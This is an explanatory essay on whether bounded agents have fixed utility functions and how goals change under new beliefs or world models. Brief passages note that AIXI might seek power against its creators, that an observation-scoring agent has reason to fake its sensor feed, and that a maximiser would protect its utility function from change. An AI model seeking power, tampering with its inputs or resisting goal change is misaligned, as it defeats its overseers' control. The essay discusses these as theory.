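# Fixed Utility Functions and Goal Revision in Bounded Agents

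## What does it mean for an agent to have a fixed utility function?

In decision theory, economics and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a chess program. The standard formal model of an agent includes a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, or to each whole course of events, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility under its beliefs, and its utility function stays the same for as long as the agent exists. An agent that always chooses this way is called a utility maximiser.

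Real agents fit the standard model badly. They have limited memory, little time to think and incomplete knowledge of the world, and some of them change their goals. A student who enrols to become a surgeon may leave wanting to teach. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much of this the model can accommodate, and about what should replace it where it fails. They disagree partly because "fixed" is harder to define than it looks.

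### Choosing by expected utility

In the model in *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), an agent receives an observation and takes an action at each step. Its history is everything it has seen and done so far, and a policy is a rule that gives the next action for every possible history. The agent also has a world model, an internal description of what exists and how it behaves. Levine's version specifies which states of the world produce which observations and how actions change the state. Together, the world model and a policy give a probability to every complete course of events τ. Each τ has a utility u(τ), and the agent chooses the policy that maximizes the average of u(τ), weighted by those probabilities.

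As observations arrive, the agent updates its beliefs about the state of the world. Levine keeps the world model itself constant and admits that this is somewhat unrealistic, since real agents revise their world models too. The function u is also constant, so it has no time index.

A doctor's appointment, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, illustrates the arithmetic. The appointment may catch a disease early or waste an afternoon. Suppose the patient thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that she has the disease, and her utilities are 100 for being well with the afternoon free, 99 for being well after a pointless appointment, 80 for being ill and treated early, and 0 for being ill and treated late.

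- Going: 0.98 × 99 + 0.02 × 80 = 98.62
- Staying at home: 0.98 × 100 + 0.02 × 0 = 98.00

She goes. If she reads something reassuring and lowers the chance to 1 per cent, going comes to 98.81 and staying at home to 99.00, so she stays at home, even though her utility function is unchanged. Her choice switches when the chance is 1 in 81.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The numbers 99 and 80 look arbitrary, and one might doubt that anybody has such numbers. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern answered the doubt in the 1940s with a theorem about lotteries, a lottery being any list of outcomes with a probability attached to each. They considered an agent whose preferences between lotteries meet four axioms:

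- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, it prefers L to N.
- Continuity: tiny changes in probability do not produce abrupt reversals of preference.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was.

For any such agent there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected value of u. Multiplying every value of u by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes no choice, and u is otherwise unique.

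The proof constructs the utility function from choices. It assigns 100 to the patient's best outcome and 0 to her worst, then finds the probability of the best outcome at which she is indifferent between early treatment for certain and a gamble between her best and worst outcomes. If that probability is 80 per cent, early treatment gets a utility of 80. The number summarises what she would choose. It does not measure pleasure, and she need never have calculated it.

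All of this concerns preferences at one time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* states the theorem only for an agent's judgements "at a given time", and it applies the same point to experiments that seem to show that people have intransitive preferences. Many of these experiments compare a person's choices at different times, and a mismatch between those choices shows only that she changed her mind, which violates none of the axioms.

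Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee on Monday and coffee to tea on Friday. If his preferences on each day satisfy the axioms, the theorem gives one utility function for Monday and another for Friday, but it doesn't constrain how the two are related. This remains true if he ranks whole futures, including what he drinks on Friday. His Monday function then covers Friday's events, but it still represents his Monday ranking, and on Friday he may rank the same futures differently.

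The theorem doesn't limit what an agent can prefer either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the field as dealing with how an agent's attitudes fit together, setting aside which values are appropriate. Someone who prefers illness to health can satisfy all four axioms. So constancy over time is a further assumption that needs its own arguments. Its defenders argue, for example, that traders could drain money from an agent whose preferences shift, or that a utility maximiser would have reason to protect its utility function from change.

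### Bounded agents

A bounded agent has limited memory, computation and knowledge. The standard model accounts for limited knowledge by having the agent work with probabilities, but it doesn't account for limited memory or computation. Exact updating of beliefs takes a great deal of computation, as Levine notes, and the set of possible courses of events grows exponentially. Herbert Simon, the economist who introduced the term "bounded rationality", often illustrated this with chess, where a player who tried to solve the game exactly would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe.

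Simon proposed that limited agents satisfice, meaning that they examine options until one meets a preset threshold, called the aspiration level, and then stop. A driver who wants a parking space within five minutes' walk takes the first one she finds, without checking whether there is a better one nearby. She needs a threshold but not a ranking of all the parking spaces in town. That threshold can change. In a later version by Reinhard Selten, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on bounded rationality, each of several goals has its own aspiration level, and the agent raises or lowers the levels as she learns what is feasible. If someone starts out looking for two bedrooms near the station and settles for one, we can't tell from the threshold alone whether she now wants less or still wants what she always did and has learned what the market offers.

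The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian thought Simon's work was useful for describing real decision-makers but found no general method in it for designing one. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, they therefore look for the best program rather than the best action. They call an agent perfectly rational if it follows the best possible rule for choosing actions from its observations. Usually no program on a real machine can follow that rule, because the next observation arrives before the calculation ends. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program l that has the highest expected value V(l, M, **E**) of all the programs its machine M can run, averaged over the environments **E** it may face.

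One example is an ordinary personal computer with eight megabytes of memory, playing chess under tournament rules. A program that searches every line to the end of the game would choose perfect moves but run out of time and lose. But only finitely many programs fit in the memory, so at least one must have the best expected score against the given opponents. Such a program is bounded-optimal even if many of its moves are second-rate.

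They also give an example of a machine with three decision procedures. One returns an answer of quality 0.2 after 2 seconds, another 0.5 after 5 seconds, and the slowest 0.7 after 7 seconds. With a known deadline of 6 seconds, the best program runs the 5-second procedure. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any moment within 10 seconds, running all three from fastest to slowest and returning the best finished answer at the deadline has an expected quality of 0.25. Running the slowest procedure alone has an expected quality of only 0.21, even though its answers are the best, because it finishes in time only three times in ten.

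Russell and Subramanian's framework treats the utility function as external to the agent, which matters a good deal for changing goals. The function defines the designer's problem, and the agent's program may contain an explicit copy of it or no trace of it. "The agent has a fixed utility function" can therefore mean that somebody scores the agent by an unchanging standard, or that an unchanging function inside the agent drives its choices. Their main example, a mail-sorting machine, meets the first description whatever its program looks like.

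### Four things people call a change of goals

Suppose a birdwatcher wants to see every species that breeds in Britain. This is a final goal for her, meaning she pursues it for its own sake and not as a means to anything else.

Suppose the ferry to a remote island stops running, so a traveler books a flight instead. She has changed her means. If she had been saving for months to buy a ferry pass, she might say that her goal had changed, but she has only dropped an intermediate target.

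A year later she notices that several entries on her list, birds she glimpsed for a second in fog, give her no satisfaction. She decides that she wanted to see each bird well enough to know it, and she goes back for them. Here she has learned more about a goal she already held. A modeller can represent this without changing the utility function, by letting utility depend on a fact about her preferences that she does not yet know. She then learns about that fact from experience, just as she learns about the weather.

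Then taxonomists announce that one of the species on her list is really two. Her old sighting might count for one of them, for both, or for neither until she checks her photographs. Because her goal was about species, she has to restate it in terms of the new classification, which is goal translation. She formed the original goal before this question could arise, so it doesn't determine the answer, and more than one restatement would be faithful to it.

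Finally, she spends a summer volunteering on a marsh. She comes to care that the marsh survives, whether or not she ever sees anything there, and the list stops mattering to her. This is goal revision, a change in final goals, and no discovery about ferries or species lists explains it.

The four cases are harder to tell apart than the examples suggest. When she goes back for the birds in the fog, she says she wanted a good view all along, but the experience may have given her a new preference that she then read back into the past. Watching her would not settle the matter, because beliefs and goals produce behaviour together and, as Levine points out, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a world model with a goal. Without further assumptions, nobody can recover both from behaviour alone, even in principle. A neighbour who knows only that she has stopped driving to the coast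 at weekends could reasonably suspect any of the four.

### The re-description problem

A worse difficulty remains even for an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation. For any policy, however erratic, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to a course of events if every action in it is the one the policy prescribes for the history up to that point, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets utility 1 with certainty, and no agent can get more. So the policy maximises the expected value of a utility function that never changes. This construction works for a man who saves money for ten years and then burns it, and for our birdwatcher before and after the marsh.

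We can describe any agent as having a fixed utility function, so the description doesn't rule out any behavior. We must already know the agent's policy to write the function down, so the function doesn't help us predict what the agent will do. The claim is informative only if we restrict which utility functions are allowed.

Whether a fixed utility function fits an agent's choices can depend on what the function is allowed to take into account. A woman pays a removal firm to move her from the north flat to the south flat, pays it again six months later to move her back, and keeps repeating this. If utility may depend only on which flat she lives in and how much money she has, no fixed function fits (assuming she would rather keep her money), because the first move implies that the south flat is better by more than the fee, and the second implies the reverse. If utility may also depend on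 the month, a fixed function fits. Adding the month could be just a trick to make the function fit, but it could also describe her preferences accurately, since the south flat may be unbearable in August.

A restriction on what counts as a utility function can be too tight or too loose. Some writers define the function only over states of the world, excluding the agent's own actions, while others require it to be short to write down. A more demanding test is to fix the function in advance and then change the situation. Levine does this with a thermostat, which we might say assigns high utility to a warm room. If we rewire it to control a cooling unit, every fall in temperature triggers more cooling, so the room only gets colder. On the usual assumption that a maximiser would know about the new wiring, the proposed function wrongly predicts that the thermostat will avoid cooling the room.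 A function that assigns 1 to whatever the thermostat does could not fail this test.

### Stable tastes and accumulated experience

The most serious attempt to explain apparent changes in taste with an unchanging utility function is Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977). They propose that economists treat tastes like the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. When behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes. In Stigler and Becker's view, saying that someone's tastes changed ends the inquiry without explaining anything.

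Their model makes this possible by distinguishing what people buy from what they want. Households get utility from "commodities" such as music appreciation, rather than directly from market goods. They produce these commodities at home from purchased goods, their own time and their skills. Each commodity has a shadow price, which is what it costs the household to produce one more unit.

Their first example answers a remark by Alfred Marshall, who had observed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker write utility as U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else, and U never changes. Appreciation depends on listening time and on a stock of "music capital". The stock grows with past appreciation and with education. The shadow price of appreciation at a given age is then

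w / MP − A

where w is the value of an hour, MP is the extra appreciation that one more hour yields, and A is the value of the future listening time that today's practice will save. As the stock grows, MP rises and the price tends to fall, at least while the listener is young. She consumes more appreciation for the same reason that people buy more of anything that has become cheaper.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a listener needs an hour to produce one unit of appreciation as a novice and half an hour once she is experienced. If the shorter time per unit leads her to triple her consumption, her listening time rises from one hour to an hour and a half. If she raises her consumption only by half, her listening time falls to 45 minutes. In the model, then, hours spent on music grow with exposure when demand is elastic, meaning that consumption responds strongly to the time each unit takes.

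With heroin, past use instead depletes the stock, so each unit of euphoria takes more of the drug to produce, and the shadow price of euphoria rises. The user gets less euphoria over time, but he uses more heroin if his demand for euphoria is inelastic enough. Stigler and Becker draw the unusual conclusion that addiction results from inelastic demand rather than causing it. They also infer that a tax will reduce the use of harmfully addictive goods only a little, and the use of beneficially addictive goods much more.

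They extend the approach to advertising, which John Kenneth Galbraith had accused of creating wants. In their model, an advertisement changes what consumers believe, correctly or not, about how much prestige or nourishment a product provides. In their account, older people also adapt less than the young to rapid social change, even though their tastes are the same, because they have more skills suited to the previous conditions and fewer years to benefit from learning new ones.

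Stigler and Becker also keep the utility function fixed by adding a variable, but theirs accumulates by a stated rule and has consequences that someone could check. This makes their approach much better than assigning a utility of 1 to whatever the policy does. In the birdwatcher's terms, they show that much of what looks like goal revision may be new means, changed beliefs or growing skill. They say that their general thesis cannot be proved directly, and admit that they cannot explain why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart. Their claim that tastes are alike across people is weaker than their claim that tastes are stable over time. Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014) reused Stigler and Becker's title, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, for an experiment that measured attitudes to risk, competitiveness and confidence at a single point in time, and found considerable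 differences between individuals.

The model leaves out disagreement between an earlier self and a later one. The young listener has reason to sit through concerts she barely enjoys because she has the same utility function at twenty and at forty, and it already counts the appreciation she will have later. In the heroin case, Stigler and Becker conclude that a user who accurately foresaw the consequences and went ahead is better off than if someone had prevented him. He may wish the later consequences were milder, but within the model he cannot look back and judge that he had been pursuing the wrong thing. Some people describe leaving an addiction, a career or a religion as making that judgment.

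An opinion piece in Mises Daily objected that Stigler and Becker rule out changes in taste by definition, because they posit constant tastes that nobody ever sees. This is too harsh on the music example, which yields predictions about price, but it is a fair warning about more abstract commodities. Someone could say that the birdwatcher always wanted fulfilment, and that she used to produce it with a list and now produces it with a marsh. A choice between two outcomes would test this. In the first, the marsh survives and she never hears of it again. In the second, a developer drains it while she goes on believing that it thrives. If she wants only fulfilment, she should take the second. If she takes the first, a defender of fixed tastes can still add "survival of the marsh" to her utility function and say that it was there through all the years of the list but had not yet affected her choices,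 though he would be writing the function after seeing what she chose.

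## Can a finite agent have a utility function over complete worlds?

In the standard model, a utility function takes complete courses of events, or fully specified worlds, as inputs. An agent that lives inside its world cannot store a complete description of even one, because the description would have to cover everything outside the agent as well as the contents of its memory, and so would not fit in that memory. The agent can't list the possible worlds either, because there are far too many, as with Simon's chess positions.

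A utility function can be a rule instead of a table. "One point for every living whale" covers every world, and we can understand it without picturing each one. Applying it is harder, because the agent has to look for the whales in its world model, which *Values*, a web page on open problems in the theory of agents, describes as an enormously reduced and probably lossy version of the world. If the model is wrong, it's unclear what score the real world gets, and a later change of model may leave the rule meaningless. An agent can also care about its own internal states, such as pain, and then its model has to include the agent itself.

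A finite agent can evaluate something smaller than a complete world, either its own record of actions and observations or single propositions. It can also keep the utility function over complete worlds and estimate that function's values.

### Scoring the agent's own history

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, needs no description of the world. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every environment that some program could generate and weights each environment ν by 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that generates ν. It then follows the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

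*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a general utility function u on histories, and rewards can be omitted altogether. An earlier example is Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, which explores because it values surprise.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if u is continuous, meaning that as a history gets longer, the best and worst ways it could continue get closer and closer in utility. Events far enough in the future then make little difference. If u is not continuous, an optimal policy may not exist. In their example, an agent can press a button once for a reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which it presses. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9, and at step 100 it earns 0.99. Never pressing gives no reward, but pressing one step later is always better, so no policy is best.

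Some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing predictions partway through. Wyeth and Hutter compare treating this as the agent's death with treating it as ignorance of what comes next, in which case they assume the worst continuation. In one of their examples, the agent chooses 1 or 2 at each step and gets that number, multiplied by 2^(−t), as its reward. Each choice of 2 carries a one-in-two chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. If the ending is treated as death, always choosing 2 is worth 2/3 and always choosing 1 is worth 1. If it is treated as ignorance, the worst continuation still gives the agent 1 × 2^(−t) at each step, so always choosing 2 is worth 4/3 and is the better policy.

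The ignorance reading also has an advantage in computability. Suppose a program can approximate both u and the environment's probabilities from below, producing estimates that rise towards the true value with no indication of how far below it they are. Then, for continuous u, a program can approximate the expected utility of the best policy in the same way. On the death reading this can fail, for instance when rewards can be negative. But the result doesn't give an agent a way to identify the best policy. If one policy's estimate is 0.6 and another's is 0.5, the second may still rise to 0.9. Wyeth and Hutter say their theorem does not directly improve on the known approximations to AIXI.

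AIXI is not a finite agent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that because no program can compute AIXI, AIXI falls outside the class of environments it considers and cannot model itself as part of its world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to deal with this. It also describes a "dogmatic prior", under which AIXI is nearly certain that departing from some policy π will bring zero reward forever. An AIXI with this prior may follow π forever, and an observer could easily mistake π for its goal.

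The main objection to scoring histories is that it rewards control of the signal, and more computing power wouldn't remove this problem. Wyeth and Hutter cite Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) in saying that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they gave it. The problem applies to observations in general. Suppose the birdwatcher who came to care about a marsh follows it through a camera. If a developer drains the marsh and plays an old recording into the feed, her history is the same as it would have been with a living marsh, so any function of histories gives the two cases the same number. If faking the feed is easier than protecting the marsh, an agent that only wants the right pictures has a reason to fake it.

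Since histories include actions, u could penalise tampering, but the designer would have to foresee every way to tamper. u could instead score a history by the probability that the marsh is alive, given that history. Splicing in a recording would then lower the score. I think this is the right repair, but estimating that probability requires a model that includes marshes, so the goal is no longer about observations alone.

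If u is fixed, the agent's estimate of a policy changes only through new observations or further calculation, not through a change of goal. Moving from the death reading to the ignorance reading would be goal revision, because the agent could do it without new evidence or further calculation, and Wyeth and Hutter show that the worst-case rule amounts to ordinary expected utility with different utilities for histories that break off.

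### Desirability without worlds

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a decision theory in the 1960s in which the agent evaluates propositions. Each proposition A has a probability P(A) and a desirability V(A), which measures how welcome the news of A would be. If A and B are incompatible, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose the birdwatcher gives a 30 per cent chance to the council buying the marsh, which she values at 80, and a 10 per cent chance to a charity buying it, which she values at 100. The desirability of "the council or the charity buys it" is (0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × 100) / 0.4 = 85. If she then learns that the charity is more likely to buy it and the two probabilities swap, the desirability rises to 95, even though she still values each purchase the same.

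The 80 is an average over ways the council might manage the marsh, and she can break it down further whenever that seems worth the effort. In *A note on the scaling of desirability*, Schwarz suggests removing the influence of beliefs by looking at maximally specific propositions. But these are complete worlds, and the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms assume there aren't any, because one can always add detail to a proposition. So a finite agent never has to finish breaking its values down, and those values always depend partly on its beliefs.

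A change in desirability is poor evidence of a change in goals. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) shows that as an agent becomes certain of a proposition, its desirability must approach that of a tautology, which Jeffrey set at zero, because learning what she already believes gives her no news. If "the marsh survives" has a probability of 25 per cent and a desirability of 6, then "the marsh doesn't survive" has a desirability of −2. When the probability of survival rises to 75 per cent and nothing else changes, the desirabilities become 2 and −6. The gap between them is still 8, so she cares as much as before about whether the marsh survives.

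Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, treats preference change as a matter of judgement, and not as the mechanical output of fixed desires plus information. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, examines the formula that Bradley's model gives when tastes change and beliefs do not:

v\*(X) = v(X) + Σ [v\*(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × p(Aᵢ | X)

Here the Aᵢ are the alternatives whose desirability has changed, and the asterisk marks values after the change. Suppose that joining a bird club would give her a 70 per cent chance of a summer on the marsh and a 30 per cent chance of one on the coast. If a summer on the marsh has become 10 units more desirable to her and one on the coast 5 units less, joining becomes 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5 units more desirable.

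This formally defines goal revision as a change in v while p stays the same. However, Grüne-Yanoff reports that, with some choice of alternatives, the rule can turn any pair of beliefs and desires into any other, so it excludes no change. It can also leave open which preferences the agent should adopt. For example, someone might prefer Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese, and then come to prefer Chinese to Afghan. Three orderings fit the new preference, and Bradley's model provides no basis for choosing among them. Grüne-Yanoff wants a principle of conservatism, under which the agent changes no more than consistency requires. If we count reversed pairs, this principle rules out only Chinese first, Bangladeshi second and Afghan last, which reverses all three pairs, while the other two orderings reverse two each.

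The definition also assumes that we can tell p and v apart. When desirabilities are bounded, the agent's preferences aren't enough to do this. In the example with a 25 per cent chance of survival and desirabilities of 6 and −2, we can multiply each probability by 1 + V/10, where V is the outcome's desirability, and divide each desirability by the same factor. The chance of survival becomes 40 per cent and the desirabilities become 3.75 and −2.5. If we do this to every proposition, and 1 + V/10 is always positive, the averaging rule still holds and every preference stays the same. The same person could count as hopeful and mildly concerned, with the 40 per cent chance, or as pessimistic and more concerned, with the 25 per cent chance.

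### Demski's case against utility functions

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski uses the Jeffrey-Bolker framework to argue against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, worlds are physical configurations of the universe, utility is a function of worlds, and a program can calculate that function to any desired accuracy. Demski admits that he has never seen anyone defend the whole view in writing.

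His counterexample is another button. Pressing it on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can write a world as a string of digits, with a 1 on the day of the press and 0 on the others. A program looking for the 1 never finishes on the string of zeros, and if it stops early, it may miss a later 1. So no program can compute even this simple utility function.

An agent that evaluates propositions doesn't have to examine the whole string. In Demski's example, the agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to never pressing the button and 2^(−(t+1)) to pressing it on day t, so its expected utility is 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it ever presses falls to 1/3 and its expected utility to −3.3. After three days, the figures are 1/9 and −7.8. Pressing now has a utility of 10, which is higher than the expected utility of waiting, so the agent presses immediately.

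A review posted under Demski's essay gives a case where this fails. Someone generates a random program by flipping coins, and the button goes down on round n if the program halts after n steps. We can calculate the probabilities for any finite number of rounds. But the probability that the button ever goes down is Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program halts, and no program can calculate that to arbitrary accuracy. So evaluating propositions helps with some uncomputable utility functions but not others.

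The reviewer also doubts that anyone needs such functions. They are discontinuous, so an optimal policy may not exist, as with Wyeth and Hutter's button. The reviewer considers the framework incomplete until someone specifies the language of the propositions, explains how observations change the propositions' desirability, and proves something useful about the result. One could also keep the utility function and give it two inputs, "pressed at some point" and "never pressed", which makes utility trivial to compute and leaves all the difficulty in the probabilities.

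Demski later wrote that he had set up a false dichotomy to make three points at once: agents can have beliefs about events without worlds, they can have utilities for events without worlds, and an uncomputable utility function seems less strange on that view. The first two points are what matter for a finite agent, and they still hold after the review. But coherence is still difficult, because the agent has to know that A and B are incompatible to apply the averaging rule, and finding that out can take more reasoning than it has time for.

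### Utility as an unfinished calculation

Suppose a conservation trust has a program that simulates the next two centuries under any plan for a marsh and scores the plan between 0 and 1, but a single run takes longer than the trust can wait. The trust has a utility function, but even with a full description of a plan, it doesn't know the plan's utility.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect reasoner would already be certain of the digit.

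"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner's probability for the sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell. Each day the reasoner sets new prices while a slow theorem prover adds to the list of proven sentences. A trader exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader whose strategy runs in polynomial time (reasonably fast) can exploit it.

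Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for any such theorem prover. Its prices converge, because if a price kept swinging, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability. They also reflect useful patterns well before the proofs appear. If exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true but it's hard to tell which, the seven prices soon add up to about 3. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues list twelve standards for such reasoning. They designed logical inductors to meet only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten follow.

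The trust could use such prices to estimate its plan's score. Suppose shares in "the score is above 0", "above 0.25", "above 0.5" and "above 0.75" cost 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. Their average, 0.55, is a rough expected score, and more thresholds would make it finer. Then the theorem prover shows that the score can't exceed 0.75, and the prices move to 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The estimate drops to about 0.43. This change comes entirely from better calculation, since nobody has observed anything new about the marsh and the scoring program is the same.

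None of this is close to a practical method. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical because it uses resources inefficiently and has no method for choosing which questions to work on. Most of their guarantees also hold only in the long run. A reasoner that set every price to zero on day 23 would still be a logical inductor, so being one doesn't ensure that an agent's prices are reasonable on the day it has to act.

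Demski would go further and drop the scoring program. The agent would just have expectations about utility, which it could update in any way that isn't too easy to exploit. He points out that, if waiting has some benefit, such an agent could put off pressing the button forever while always believing that it will press it eventually, since no finite wait could disprove that belief.

Without the program, it is also harder to say what a changed estimate is getting closer to. Suppose the river shifts and the birdwatcher wonders whether the wetland that forms downstream is still "her" marsh. If her starting principles neither prove nor refute that it is, the probability a logical inductor assigns to the claim will still converge to a value strictly between 0 and 1, but two inductors with the same principles can converge to different values. Further thought will settle her opinion without uncovering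 an answer that already existed. In that case I would call the result a decision about her goal, even if it felt to her like working something out.

Logical induction suggests one test for whether a predicted change in evaluation is a change of goal. In the long run, a logical inductor's current estimate matches its expectation of its later estimates. If it predicted that it would value a plan more highly next month, it would raise its estimate today. Suppose a student predicts that ten years in banking will make her care more about money and less about free time, but doesn't adjust her present evaluations. She isn't treating her later view as a better calculation of what she wants now, so she is probably predicting a new goal. The test can give the wrong answer, because people also make errors that they know about and fail to correct. A man who dreads every party but enjoys it once he is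 there can predict that his evaluation will rise by midnight without any change in his goals.

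## What happens to a goal when the agent's model of the world is replaced?

A logical inductor can get better at estimating a score without changing what the score measures. Replacing the world model is more disruptive, because the old goal may refer to things that the new model doesn't contain. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives the example of an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms have no sharp boundaries and may not appear at all. Its utility function only takes states of the old model as inputs, so the agent can't make plans until it finds a way to assign utilities to states of the new one.

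De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where "ontology" means the agent's world model. An agent that scores only its own observations never has such a crisis, but it has a reason to fake them.

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong gives a similar example from physics. When physicists gave up the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, they found a new framework and extended the old results into it rather than discarding every result that mentioned the ether. Armstrong uses the term "model splintering" for the breakdown of concepts on which someone has built a goal. In a post with Rebecca Gorman, he distinguishes this from value splintering, where the goal itself becomes invalid as a result. The first can happen without the second, as when the birdwatcher learns that there is no ether and carries on with her list.

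### Translating a utility function

De Blanc works with models that have a finite number of hidden states, which the agent can't observe directly. At each step, the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and that state produces an observation. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another table, A, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent has the same possible actions and observations in both models, because its body hasn't changed.

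The utility function U gives a number to each state of the old model, O₀. De Blanc constructs a map φ from the states of the new model, O₁, to those of O₀, and gives each new state the utility of the old state it corresponds to. The map runs from new to old because only the old states already have utilities. The map can be uncertain. If a new state corresponds to one old state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3, and their utilities are 10 and 0, the new state gets a utility of 7. The combined function, U∘φ, gives a utility to every state of O₁.

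De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. If the models differ only in their labels, φ should match their states perfectly, and if the models are nearly the same, the match should be nearly perfect.

To find such a map, he adds a second one, φ⁻¹, from the old states to the new (in general it isn't a true inverse), and looks for the pair that lets each model imitate the other best. To imitate one step of the new model, the agent translates its new state into old states with φ, applies the old model's table for the action, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts, and the translated state should also produce the right observations. Both conditions should hold in the other direction too.

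He measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log[P(i)/Q(i)]. This is zero when the distribution Q is the same as P, and it grows as Q gives less probability to things that P makes likely. Adding up the divergences for all states, he chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the two observation terms, which conflicts with his description in the text.)

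### Four cells that turn out to be five

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells.

To find the maps, de Blanc used hill-climbing, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements until none helps. Different starting points led to different stopping points. The best of ten runs gave this translation:

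| New cell | Matching old cells | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent still heads for the right end of the corridor, as most people would expect. De Blanc thinks the only other plausible answer is that it heads for the position one step short of the right end, because the corridor is longer than the agent had thought.

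The imitation is much worse in the middle of the corridor. A step right from new cell 3 always leads to new cell 4. If we multiply out the reported matrices, the old model's imitation of this step has only about a 36 per cent chance of reaching cell 4, with a 14 per cent chance of staying in cell 3 and a 50 per cent chance of arriving at the right end. This inaccuracy does no harm here, because the agent can plan with the new model and use φ only to look up utilities.

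De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it takes too much computation for large models. It also doesn't cover continuous models, models with time steps of different lengths, or an agent that gets new sensors or motors. In practice, he would have programmers list many possible models and translate the utility function into all of them before switching the agent on. The agent would then have one utility function covering every listed model, so moving between them would not change its goal. Switching to an unlisted model would still cause a crisis.

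### Where structure leaves the goal open

If the agent's goal had been to stand in old cell 2, the same map would give the five new cells utilities of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0, and the agent would go to new cell 2. This is correct if the designer wanted the agent one step from the left end. But old cell 2 was also two steps from the right end, and the designer may have chosen it to leave room for two other robots on that side. In that case the agent should stand in new cell 3.

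Both designers would have written the same utility function for the old model, and the tables for the two models are the same in both cases. So no method that uses only the models and the utility function can get both cases right, even with a faster computer or a better measure of similarity. The agent would need to know why the designer picked that cell.

The web page *Ontology identification* describes a similar case, in which an imaginary agent wants as much diamond as possible. It measures diamond by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Its designers knew about atoms but not about nuclei. Later the agent discovers protons and neutrons, and finds that carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon, which make it heavier but leave its chemical bonds the same. The agent can know every physical fact about carbon-14 and still not know whether a diamond that contains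 it should count.

A related page, *Diamond maximizer*, defines carbon as any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. This is a good definition, but choosing it settles a question that the original goal left open. *Ontology identification* compares this to asking how much we should care about chimpanzees. People who had thought only about whole human minds now know that minds have parts, and that chimpanzees have some of them, including the ability to plan, but lack complex language. Brain anatomy alone doesn't tell them how much a chimpanzee's interests matter.

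### Agents that stay in their first model

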